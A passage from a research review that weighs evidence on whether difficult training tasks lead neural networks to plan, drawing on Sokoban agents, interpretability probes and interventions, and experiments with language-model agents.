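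In *Reasoning in Transformers*, Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) later trained one network to write whole proofs and another to produce one step at a time, with a separate program applying each step and updating the list of known facts. The whole-proof network still relied on shortcuts and scored between 75% and 89% on problems from generators it hadn't trained on. The one-step network scored above 99.8% on all of them. But it was trained on intermediate steps and relied on an outside program to keep track of the proof, so its success doesn't show that a network would discover the procedure from harder problems.

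Reinforcement learning alone doesn't remove shortcuts. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained language models to answer questions about what characters in a story believe. When the data contained shortcuts, the models learned to use them under both imitation and reinforcement learning.

However, more variety can make a shortcut stop working. The agents in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) learned to choose tools from superficial cues in their instructions, but this largely disappeared when the cue matched the right tool less than about 80% of the time. This counts against the view that difficulty always strengthens heuristics, although losing one shortcut doesn't mean the agents learned to plan.

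### Heuristics as stepping stones

The best argument against this position is that accumulating heuristics may eventually lead to planning. Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument is that a long enough list of exceptions takes more space to store than a search algorithm. If each exception takes 50 bits and the search algorithm takes 2,000, search becomes the shorter solution after 40 exceptions, and sufficiently varied tasks could require far more than that.

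But training still needs a gradual path from heuristics to planning, because it doesn't compare the two finished solutions. Some heuristics could provide one. An agent that avoids pushing boxes into corners might do so by predicting where each box will end up. It could then apply the same prediction to the resulting position and avoid traps two moves away, then three. Each extension would let the agent solve more levels.

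The model that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied developed this way. It began with a slight preference for following the links forward, and training turned this into a reliable procedure that also worked on longer chains. Two-stage learning on star graphs, where several paths leave one central point, may be another case. But the model in the proof never had to compare alternative futures, and it needed easy examples to start improving. Agents that trained on only a few Sokoban levels did poorly, which also suggests that hard tasks without enough variety may not give a model a way to improve.

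Evidence from language models is mixed. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using problems that the original model solved in one to four of eight attempts. In all 26 cases where readers identified a decisive step and looked for it, the original model's wrong answers already contained that step. Training had made the model better at carrying that step through to a correct answer. But the original model could already solve each problem some of the time, so the comparison could not have revealed an entirely new ability.

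*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that prolonged training on hard problems helped models solve new ones, though the models gradually forgot how to solve some easy ones. A short training run may therefore mostly strengthen the methods a model already has, while a longer one also helps it solve new problems.

Whether exceptions lead to planning probably depends on what they compute. Training can extend a rule that predicts the result of a push. The wall-following patch makes no predictions, so an agent could learn many patches like it without getting any closer to search.

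## The case that difficulty works only in combination, with the evidence from language-model agents

According to a third position, harder tasks select for planning only when a network meets two conditions, and otherwise they strengthen its heuristics or teach it nothing. The network needs enough computation before each move to work out a plan, and it must sometimes do something like planning so that training has something to reinforce. Without both, it can't learn to plan, even when a hard task makes planning more rewarding than any heuristic.

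If this is right, the same increase in difficulty should push one network toward planning and leave another stuck. To detect this, an experiment has to vary the network's starting behavior or the computation available to it, as well as the tasks.

### Why an agent would stop to think

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) worked out when reinforcement learning would favor thinking, even though a thought earns no reward, leaves the world unchanged and delays the next reward.

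The formal setup extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in state $s$ takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It adds a thought state $\tau$ and a set of thought actions. At each step, the agent either acts or thinks. Acting can change the environment and earn reward but doesn't change the thought state, while thinking changes only the thought state and earns no reward. The agent's choices depend on both $s$ and $\tau$, so a thought may change how it behaves in the same situation.

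A perfect agent would never think in this model, because it could take the same action immediately. Thinking $k$ times before acting would multiply its expected reward by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor for later rewards.

An imperfect agent can gain from thinking. Training replaces an action with a thought only if

$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau') > q(s,\tau,a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

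Here $v(s,\tau')$ is the agent's expected reward under its current policy after the thought has changed $\tau$ to $\tau'$, and $q(s,\tau,a)$ is its expected reward from taking action $a$ immediately and staying in the same thought state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a thought that leads to an expected reward of 0.6 is worth 0.54. Training favors the thought if the best immediate action is worth 0.50, but not if it is worth 0.55. By the same comparison, the agent stops thinking when another thought would raise its expected reward by less than the delay would lower it.

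Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a row of ten squares and a goal at one end. In one thought state the agent always walks away from the goal, and in the other it always walks toward it. After one round of training, the agent has learned to switch thought states and then walk to the goal. After four rounds it no longer switches when the goal is close, and after ten it walks straight to the goal from anywhere. Thinking was a temporary way to use a skill the agent already had. If the agent had walked away from the goal in both thought states, switching would not have helped.

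A useful thought can also make a rare reward easier to find. Suppose an agent normally reaches its goal in 0.1% of attempts, but in 20% of attempts after a certain thought. If it has that thought 5% of the time, it reaches the goal this way in 1% of attempts, ten times the normal rate. If it has the thought only 0.1% of the time, it reaches the goal this way in 0.02% of attempts, and thinking barely helps. So the starting policy has to contain a better way of behaving and reach it often enough.

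In this theory, a thought can switch the agent between stored skills without predicting what will follow, so it need not be a plan. Difficulty affects the condition only indirectly. A harder task favors thinking if it lowers the value of acting immediately by more than it lowers the value of acting after a thought. If the task is so hard that the agent fails either way, both values are close to zero and training doesn't favor thinking.

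### Two stored skills in a gridworld

Hanna and Corrado tested the role of the starting policy on a 5-by-5 grid. Besides moving, an agent could output the letters A, B and C, which had no effect on the grid. They first trained a network to imitate an agent that switched letters at random, walking to the lower right corner after an A and to the upper left corner after a B. The network never saw a C in this training. They then trained it on a new task, labeled C, that required it to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left one. The only reward was 1 for completing both parts.

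The pretrained agent learned the task quickly. It output A and walked to the lower right corner, then output B and walked to the upper left. Agents that started from scratch never learned the task, whether or not they could output letters. A pretrained agent that couldn't output letters started to learn, but much more slowly. It used its own steps as a substitute for the letters, so that after two or three steps down it tended to keep going toward the lower right corner.

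In this experiment, the ability to think was useless without skills to call on. But the agent only had to put two practiced skills in the right order, not compare possible futures. The experiment also used a single task, so it can't show how difficulty would affect the result.

Hanna and Corrado then looked for the same condition in 11 language models, which they asked to add five four-digit numbers. Writing correct running totals into the prompt raised every model's accuracy, from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 49% for Llama-2-7B. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers supplied the totals, which left the model with only one addition to do. The test shows that good intermediate steps would earn these models more reward, but not that the models would write such steps themselves.

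### More computation with the same weights

Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, dispute the idea that extra computation is useful mainly because it draws on earlier training. They prove that for a given limit on computing time, there are environments where every policy within the limit does arbitrarily worse than the best policy, which needs more time. They also prove that a policy with little computation can match the best one on every training task and still fail on infinitely many longer tasks. In the second case, training on the short tasks does not reward a network for using more computation. Adding the longer tasks would, but only if the network were capable of the extra computation.

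Ghugare and colleagues separated the effect of computation from that of network size by building a network that applies one small block several times before each action. Every repetition uses the same weights, so repeating the block more often adds computation but no parameters. Going from one repetition to ten improved performance by up to ten times on tasks such as moving boxes to targets, but the gain was small on navigation tasks.

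The clearest case was Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbors. On a 4-by-5 board, the network that repeated its block ten times solved 72% of its training tasks. An ordinary network of similar size solved under 2%, and so did a deeper one with about five times as many parameters. On one of the box-moving tasks, however, the deeper network did nearly as well as the repeating one (98.8% against 99.6%). Repeating the block also produced better results on most of the longer tasks the agents hadn't trained on.

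Ghugare and colleagues tested whether extra computation helps only because a better agent collects better experience, by having one agent learn from another's. An agent with five repetitions learned to perform well from the experience of an agent with one, even though the one-repetition agent performed poorly. When they reversed the roles, the agent with one repetition did worse than if it had learned from its own experience. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the network could compute. In these tasks, the one-repetition agent had collected the experience needed for a good policy, but its simpler network couldn't make use of it.

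Ghugare and colleagues' results only partly conflict with Hanna and Corrado's, because the agents differed. Hanna and Corrado's agent had to learn that thinking was worthwhile, so its starting policy mattered. Ghugare and colleagues built the extra computation into every move, so their agents only had to learn to use it. Their agents also faced a wide variety of starting positions and goals, which discourages memorizing. The extra computation wasn't sufficient by itself, because a simpler repeating block without gates, which control how much of the previous result to keep, didn't bring the same gains. Ghugare and colleagues didn't examine whether the networks planned, so we don't know what the networks did with the extra computation.

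### Planning examples before reinforcement learning

Language models can get extra computation by writing, because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. They can also write plans, and in *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning alone teaches a model to do this well.

Their agents, all based on a language model with 8 billion parameters, played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements. An agent allowed to plan could write a new plan before any move or keep following its last one. Some agents went straight into reinforcement learning. Others first imitated 1,024 recorded runs by a larger model, which wrote a plan every 2 to 12 steps. For comparison, a further group imitated the same actions with the plans taken out. The table gives each group's average reward after reinforcement learning:

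| Before reinforcement learning | No written plans | Written plans allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation of the larger model | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Allowing the agent to plan lowered its average reward when it had seen no examples and raised the reward when it had seen some. The agent without examples still planned a great deal, writing about six times as much text as the agent with examples, but it played worse.

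More than half of the planning agent's advantage came from imitation. Before any reinforcement learning, the agent that had imitated plans averaged 0.343, compared with 0.286 for the agent that had imitated only actions. Reinforcement learning added 0.044 to the planning agent's score and 0.012 to the action-only agent's. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning needs some competent planning to build on. But the examples taught planning directly, and the game was equally hard for every agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether a harder game would have produced more planning.

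The agent used its plans. When people wrote plans for it, it followed them well enough to collect a diamond, which no agent managed on its own. Giving the agent a human-written plan is like editing a model's written reasoning to test whether the reasoning affects its behavior.

In another test, Paglieri and colleagues penalized agents for the length of their plans. The agents planned less, and their scores hardly changed. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the agents had started to plan implicitly. The scores are also consistent with another explanation, that the agents had learned heuristics good enough to make plans unnecessary, just as Hanna and Corrado's agent eventually walked to the goal without thinking.

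Paglieri and colleagues included the imitation stage partly because of *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025). They cite it as showing that a model can improve itself effectively only if its training data contains certain reasoning habits. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of habits the model already has.

### Forecasts that predict nothing

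Imitating plans doesn't guarantee that a model learns to predict. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write a forecast before it acted. The forecast described what would probably happen next and gave a percentage chance of success. The model then answered questions by searching an encyclopedia, or solved mathematics problems with code.

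On the search task, the model trained to write forecasts wrote correctly formatted ones more than 99.8% of the time. But after imitation training, it averaged 37.4% on the questions, compared with 38.2% for a model that wrote no forecasts. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 47.0% and the other model 46.1%, and on mathematics the two tied at 28.0%. A larger 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with forecasts than without.

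The forecasts help explain this. Asked who threw the overalls in Mistress Murphy's chowder, the model predicted with 100% confidence that a search would provide the answer. The same prediction would fit almost any question, so it couldn't help the model choose what to do.

Zhang and colleagues then intervened earlier. They took a copy of the model from before its specialized training and trained it on 200 billion tokens (word fragments) of records of agents at work. At random points in some of these records, they had inserted summaries of what the agent went on to do and how likely it was to succeed. The average search score after the later stages depended on whether the model also wrote forecasts:

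| Earlier training | No forecasts | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| Records with summaries of the future | 45.2% | 49.1% |

The summaries helped only when the model wrote forecasts. Zhang and colleagues raised the score further, to 50.6%, by also rewarding the model if the events it had predicted occurred and if its confidence matched the outcome. The second part of this reward was $I - (q - I)^2$, where $q$ is the model's confidence and $I$ is 1 for success or 0 for failure. A failure after a forecast of 100% gave a reward of −1, while a failure after a forecast of 60% gave −0.36.

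These gains are small, but they fit the third position, since neither ingredient did much without the other. They also contrast with the Crafter result, where imitating written plans was enough for a large improvement. One possible reason is that the next few steps in a survival game are easier to foresee than the contents of a search result.

Reinforcement learning with no imitation stage did far worse, at about 23%. The model lost the ability to use the search tool and guessed instead. This failure was in tool use, so it is weak evidence about planning, but it does show that training settled on a shortcut that still earned some reward.

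### Varying the tasks and the starting point together

All these language models had been trained on enormous amounts of human writing before the experiments began. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* by training language models from random weights on artificial crafting tasks. The model had to make a target item from a set of ingredients, using recipes it had learned in training. Short tasks took 1 to 5 steps, middle ones 6 to 8, and long ones at least 9.

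In the basic version, the model learned from written reasoning that started with the target, recalled its recipe, checked what was missing and repeated these steps for each missing ingredient. Models that learned to reason this way succeeded more often than models that learned only the correct actions, by about 46 percentage points on long tasks, which required the most lookahead, and by about 9 points on short tasks.

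Knowing every step wasn't enough for a model to plan a long sequence. After training only on short tasks, it solved 93% of those within eight attempts but none of the long ones. Adding medium-length tasks and a small share of long ones to its training raised its success on long tasks to 11%, and a larger share of long tasks raised it to 79%.

Men and colleagues then varied both the starting behavior and the difficulty of reinforcement learning. The training data for some models contained four good patterns of reasoning. Other models also saw four or eight poor patterns, in which the text picked ingredients directly, often wrongly, without working anything out. The models then trained on short, middle or long tasks with a reward only for making the target item. The table shows their average success across tasks of all lengths:

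| Patterns in the starting data | Before | After short tasks | After middle tasks | After long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| 4 good, 4 poor | 26.1% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| 4 good, 8 poor | 15.2% | 22.6% | 14.9% | 13.6% |

This is the most direct evidence for the third position. With equal numbers of good and poor patterns, long tasks helped slightly more than short ones. When poor patterns outnumbered good ones two to one, only short tasks helped, and long tasks made the model slightly worse. A model that already reasoned well gained nothing at any task length, because it had no poor patterns for training to remove.

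The weakest group could learn from the same long tasks when a model that always succeeded guided it word by word. Its success rate rose from 15.2% to 33.8%. A reward for the final result alone gave too little information because it treated the correct and incorrect steps in a long attempt alike.

Even in the group where difficulty helped, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on short tasks, which raised success by 10 points. Longer tasks added only another 2 or 3. Men and colleagues had also written the good patterns into the data themselves, so training made the model use those patterns more often but did not create them.

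### Why success in language models doesn't isolate difficulty

As of late 2026, language-model agents plan in written reasoning and finish long tasks. An agent that weighs several courses of action in writing before it acts meets the definition of planning, although it does so in text as well as in its activations. So neural networks can learn to plan, and the open question is how much of their planning came from the difficulty of their training.

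We can't tell from language-model agents whether difficulty alone produces planning, because these agents learned from text full of human plans. Recipes, itineraries, repair manuals and project schedules set out steps in order. Worked solutions and discussions of chess games also show people considering an option, predicting what would go wrong and choosing another. A model that learns to continue such text can write a plan before any reinforcement learning. Developers may then add examples of good reasoning, as Paglieri and colleagues did, before training the model on hard tasks. If the finished agent plans well, any of these stages could be responsible.

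A cleaner test would train identical copies of a model on tasks that differ only in difficulty, then repeat the experiment with a model that had never seen a plan. The experiment by Men and colleagues comes close to the first part, but even their weakest models had seen good plans.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known evidence that models don't need a separate stage of training on examples. In 2025 DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and the model's written reasoning grew longer during training. According to Hanna and Corrado, DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for marking off its thinking properly. Neither reward depended on what the thinking contained. Paglieri and colleagues mention a related case, *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which models trained by reinforcement learning began to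 write plans as comments in their code.

These cases refute the claim that a model always needs examples of planning immediately before reinforcement learning. They don't show that it can do without such examples, because pretraining had already supplied many. Reinforcement learning can also lengthen reasoning by selecting among patterns the model has already learned. In the crafting experiments, it could make reasoning longer when the better patterns in the earlier data were long, and shorter when they were short. Selection may also explain the longer reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but experiments with small models on artificial tasks can't settle that. Researchers separately dispute whether reinforcement learning can also widen the range of problems a model can solve.

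It is also unclear why reinforcement learning alone improved reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero but made planning counterproductive in Crafter. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, while Crafter is a survival game that requires long sequences of moves and rarely gives rewards. The starting models also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

The third position also has a weakness, because "planning-like behavior" is vague. When a pretrained model learns to plan, supporters can say it must already have had the beginnings of planning, and when a model fails to learn, they can say it didn't. It is much harder to say that the Sokoban agents already had the beginnings of planning, because they started from random weights, saw no examples of plans and were rewarded only for their results in the game.

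## Does reward alone produce planning? The Sokoban experiments

The standard research version of Sokoban has four boxes, four targets and a 10-by-10 board with a wall around the edge. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull, so a bad push can make the level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so probably no efficient method solves every level as boards get larger.

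Guez and colleagues gave the agent 10 points for solving a level and 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Solving a four-box level therefore earned almost 14 points. Placing three boxes and trapping the fourth earned about 1.8, because an unsolved level ran for the full 120 steps and the agent lost 1.2 points for them.

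The reward for each box encourages partial progress, so the training wasn't strictly outcome-only. But it doesn't provide intermediate supervision of a plan, because it doesn't depend on whether the box is on the right target or took a sensible route. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point even if that box then blocks the others.

### A network that repeats its computation

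The agent's network was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is laid out like the board. Each square has its own set of numbers, which the network updates using the numbers for that square and its neighbors, with the same weights for every square.

The main version stacked three of these layers and ran the whole stack three times before each move. It reused the same weights each time, so it did nine layers of computation with only three layers' worth of weights. The design contains no search procedure or model of the game, but it suits Sokoban well because a push only affects squares next to each other.

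Guez and colleagues compared it with several other networks on new levels from the easiest set:

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep network without memory) | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Network with a learned simulator of the game | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM (memory not laid out like the board) | 5% | 74% |
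| Network structured as a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Network structured as a planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The three networks with built-in planning structure did worse than the DRC, the ResNet and the ordinary convolutional network. But built-in structure can help when it fits the task closely. On a simple navigation task, the network structured as a planning algorithm solved 80% of mazes after a million steps, while the DRC solved 30%. After ten million steps, the DRC was slightly ahead.

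The flat LSTM scored low, so recurrence alone wasn't enough to score well. The ResNet solved 96% of the easy levels without any memory between moves. We can't tell from either score whether the network plans.

### Harder levels, more levels and more time

Guez and colleagues also made two harder sets of levels by generating new levels and keeping those that a trained agent failed in all ten attempts. For the medium set, they used a small DRC that solved about 95% of the easy levels, even though they erased its memory before every move. For the hard set, they trained a full DRC on easy and medium levels until it solved about 85%, then kept 3,332 new medium levels that it failed.

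A "hard" level in these experiments is therefore one that a particular earlier network failed to solve. A level could be in the hard set because its solution was long, its board was cramped or it contained an unusual trap. The agent used to filter the medium levels couldn't carry any computation over from one move to the next, so the filter may have favored levels where extra computation helps.

Trained DRC agents solved about 5% more of the medium levels when Guez and colleagues gave them up to ten extra thinking steps, while a flat LSTM didn't improve.

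The researchers also varied the number of easy levels in training. With 10,000 levels, the full DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. For a smaller DRC, with one layer that ran once per move, the gap was 33.5 points. The full DRC's performance also fell less when levels had more boxes than in training. Going from four boxes to seven reduced its performance by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for the smaller one.

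Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of their training levels than networks trained on larger sets did, although 1,000 levels might seem few enough to memorize. Guez and colleagues think this is because a network can only memorize a solution after finding it. A large set contains levels easy enough to solve early on, and practice on those helps with harder ones. They call this a "natural curriculum".

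These results make memorization an unlikely explanation for the DRC's success, but the network could still be using general rules that happen to work better when it has more time. Researchers had to examine the network's internals to find out.

### Reading plans from the network's memory

Bush and colleagues studied a DRC that had trained for 250 million steps on easy levels only. Besides the probe for where the agent would walk, they trained one to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Each probe used only the numbers for one square in one layer. Both did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Letting them also use the neighboring squares barely improved their predictions, so the network evidently stored this information square by square.

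The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes changed while the network was still computing. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several could grow at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which looks for a path from both ends.

In one level, the network's first route took a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This route was short but impossible, because the box would have blocked the agent from getting around to its far side. After more computation, the network replaced it with a longer route that worked. This kind of mistake is hard to avoid with a simple rule about the current board. The network also revised its routes when the researchers added or removed walls partway through a level.

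These examples are suggestive, but the researchers chose them and built the levels to make plans easy to see. A more systematic test used 1,000 episodes that began with five thinking steps, during which the board didn't change. The probes predicted the agent's later behavior better as the network kept computing, so the agent's eventual plan was forming during those steps.

### Changing the plan

A probe can detect a plan that the agent doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also intervened. They designed levels with a short solution and a long one, then changed the network's memory to favor the long one. In half of the levels, the choice was between two paths for the agent, and in the other half between two routes for a box. There were 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level the long way:

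| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Changes along random directions sometimes worked too, and their success varied greatly by direction. The evidence is therefore weakest for box routes in the first layer and strongest for those in the third, where the probe directions worked about 20 times as often as random ones.

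However, the levels were simple enough that an agent could solve most of them without looking far ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a tougher test on the hard set. They trained their own DRC on easy levels for two billion steps, with a larger penalty of 0.1 per step. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is longer than the median solution to an easy level (30 steps).

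When the researchers changed the planned direction of a box, the box went the new way 49% of the time. In many of the failures, the new direction would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap, the figure was 82.5%. The network could be resisting bad pushes because it predicts their consequences, or because it follows a simple rule against pushing boxes into walls. In most cases, the agent also returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped intervening. Changing the agent's own planned path worked only 7% of the time, probably because the network mainly plans for boxes and works out the agent's steps from that.

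### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle, back to where it had started, without touching a box. This seems wasteful, because even the shortest circle takes two steps, which incurs 0.2 points in penalties and, at the study's discount rate, reduces the value of all later rewards by about 6%.

They concluded that the agent usually does this to get more computing time before a push it can't undo. Several findings support this:

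- Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was least complete.
- At the start of a circle, the probe's score for predicting later box moves was 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments without one. The score then rose about 60% faster per step during circles.
- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.

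They also trained new agents that could stand still, at a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller that penalty, the more these agents stood still instead of circling, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same.

Hanna and Corrado's theory predicts this sort of stalling when an agent gains more from the extra time than it loses through the delay. Unlike their gridworld agent, which needed pretrained skills, the Sokoban agent learned to stall from reward alone. However, its architecture already gave it a memory that kept changing while it stalled.

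The extra time mainly prevented hasty pushes. In levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. In one level, it pushed a box toward its target and blocked the path of a second box. With time to think, it placed the boxes in an order that kept the path open.

Taufeeque and colleagues measured how many more levels the agent solved with eight thinking steps than with none. Most of this gain appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. Later it held steady or increased on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones.

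They speculate that the network learned better heuristics for when to think on medium levels. A simpler explanation is that the agent came to solve more medium levels without extra thinking time, leaving fewer that the extra time could help it solve. In either case, the value of extra computation depended on how hard a level was compared with what the agent could already do. The training levels were the same throughout, so this finding is about the difficulty of the test levels, not the training levels.

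### How the network builds a path

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compared the values of several complete plans before choosing one, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it refined a plan without explicit search. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of the same network.

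The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, the numbers represent future moves. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right.

Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the agent's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

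Paths grow through small sets of weights that the researchers call plan-extension kernels. Suppose a target is six squares to the right of a box, with nothing in between. In simplified form, the process goes like this:

1. The network activates "box right" on the box's own square and on the square just before the target.
2. One kernel extends the path forward from the box by a square, and another extends it backward from the target.
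3. After the two kernels have run twice, the segments meet, and the path is complete.

Other kernels let a path turn a corner. They are weaker, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels pass these back along the path and erase it, so an alternative path can grow. If a box has two possible paths, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good paths, both stayed active. Some channels also store moves for later, so two boxes can cross the same square in different directions at different times.

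This comes close to the definition of planning, because the network forms possible sequences of pushes, rejects those that run into obstacles and acts on what remains. The kernels also contain part of a world model, since they encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it.

But the network evaluates its plans crudely. The path channels don't represent how long a path is, even though the network loses points for each step. It usually takes the shorter path only because a shorter path connects sooner. It also makes elementary mistakes, and in one level it kept trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

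Taufeeque and colleagues go further and describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. They argue that the numbers in the path channels work somewhat like values, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. Whether this amounts to an internal objective is debatable because the network never computes a score for a whole plan, so the evidence that it optimizes is weaker than the evidence that it plans.

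The mechanism also suggests how training could produce planning gradually. A kernel that extends a path by one square is useful immediately, for boxes close to their targets. Because the network applies the same kernel repeatedly, an improvement that helps with short paths also helps with longer ones. This would weaken the argument for heuristics that a search procedure may be useless until all its parts are in place. The researchers found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting weights. However, they analyzed finished networks and didn't trace how the kernels developed.

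The same reuse lets the mechanism work on boards much larger than those in training. Making the extension kernels 1.4 times stronger enabled the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level. In the earlier study, the researchers had replaced the last part of the network, which accepts only 10-by-10 boards, with simple probes. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 by 10 in both dimensions. It solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on all larger ones, however much computing time it had.

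### Can AI researchers find the same plans?

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents the Sokoban game, a trained network and the question of whether such networks form internal plans. The teams had no access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' paper. Du and Chung divided that paper's findings into 11 parts and counted how many the teams found and supported with evidence.

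Over three runs, the teams recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings (75.8%). They recovered almost all the findings about probes, but only about 60% of those about how plans form and about interventions, and they missed the bidirectional planning. Recovery fell to 57.9% without two features meant to keep the agents from changing direction too soon. Other AI research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the findings.

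This is some evidence for the original analysis, but the evidence isn't fully independent. The question pointed the agents toward internal plans, and the paper may have been in their language models' training data. Chung is also an author of both papers. Since the teams received a finished network, they couldn't investigate what had made it plan.

### What caused the planning

The Sokoban experiments show that a network can learn to plan without examples of plans, a search procedure or a model of the game. This counts against any version of the third position in which an agent must be able to plan a little before reward can help. But Guez et al. and Taufeeque et al. both kept the reward for each box, so their results don't show whether a reward only for solved levels would have been enough.

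The DRC's architecture helped, but other networks also learned something like planning. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a 24-block ResNet, which improved its routes layer by layer instead of over time. Interventions worked on the ResNet too, especially in the first layer, though Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary. Taufeeque and colleagues also found plans in their own ResNet and in a DRC with one layer that ran once per move. This small DRC's plans were less accurate further ahead, which fits the idea that computation limits how far a network can plan.

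Taufeeque and colleagues' success rates suggest that the architecture mostly affects how quickly a network learns. They trained all of these networks on easy levels:

| Network | Training steps | Easy levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| ResNet | 1 billion | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| DRC | 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| ResNet | 2 billion | 97.9% | 59.4% |
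| DRC | 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

The ResNet needed ten times as much training as the DRC to solve 95.4% of the easy levels, but once both had reached that score, they did about equally well on medium levels. When both solved 97.9% of the easy levels, the DRC did modestly better on the medium ones.

Variety also seems to matter, since networks trained on 1,000 levels instead of the full 900,000 did poorly even on those 1,000. But Guez and colleagues measured only behavior in that experiment, so it's unclear whether these networks planned worse or didn't plan at all.

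Both groups that looked inside these networks had trained them on the easiest set of levels. This doesn't show that planning can develop without especially hard levels, because the easy set includes some much harder ones. The agent that filtered the medium set solved about 95% of the easy levels, so at most about 5% of them, or 45,000 of the 900,000, could have passed its filter. Many of the other levels are simple, though a careless push can make even a simple level unsolvable. It is unclear whether the harder levels were essential to the planning or contributed at all.

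Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it, but the results are too limited to add much evidence. Their original probe for the agent's path found little. Probes limited to the next 16 steps worked better and showed what looked like short routes toward nearby goals, which the agent often revised. The researchers report no interventions in this game. If the agent does plan there, its plans are shorter and less stable than in Sokoban, perhaps because the ghosts keep changing the situation.

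Guez and colleagues came closest to varying difficulty alone when they trained the same network on either easy or medium levels. After a billion steps on medium levels, the network solved 91.5% of the medium test levels. Taufeeque and colleagues' version solved 70.4% of them after a billion steps on easy levels. The comparison is rough because the two versions had different step penalties. The medium training set also had half as many levels as the easy one, so variety changed along with difficulty.

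More importantly, nobody looked for plans in the network trained on medium levels. It may have scored higher because it planned further ahead, extended the same paths more reliably or learned rules for common traps. None of these studies both varied the difficulty of training and checked how that affected the network's plans.

Such an experiment would train identical networks on equally large sets of levels, with the sets differing only in one respect, such as the length of the shortest solution. It would then test each network with the existing probes, interventions and thinking steps. If difficulty promotes planning, the networks trained on longer solutions should form accurate plans further ahead and change their behavior when researchers edit those plans. If difficulty mainly strengthens heuristics, those networks' scores should rise without much change in how far ahead they plan.

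## Can a network discover a multi-step plan from the final answer alone? The graph experiments

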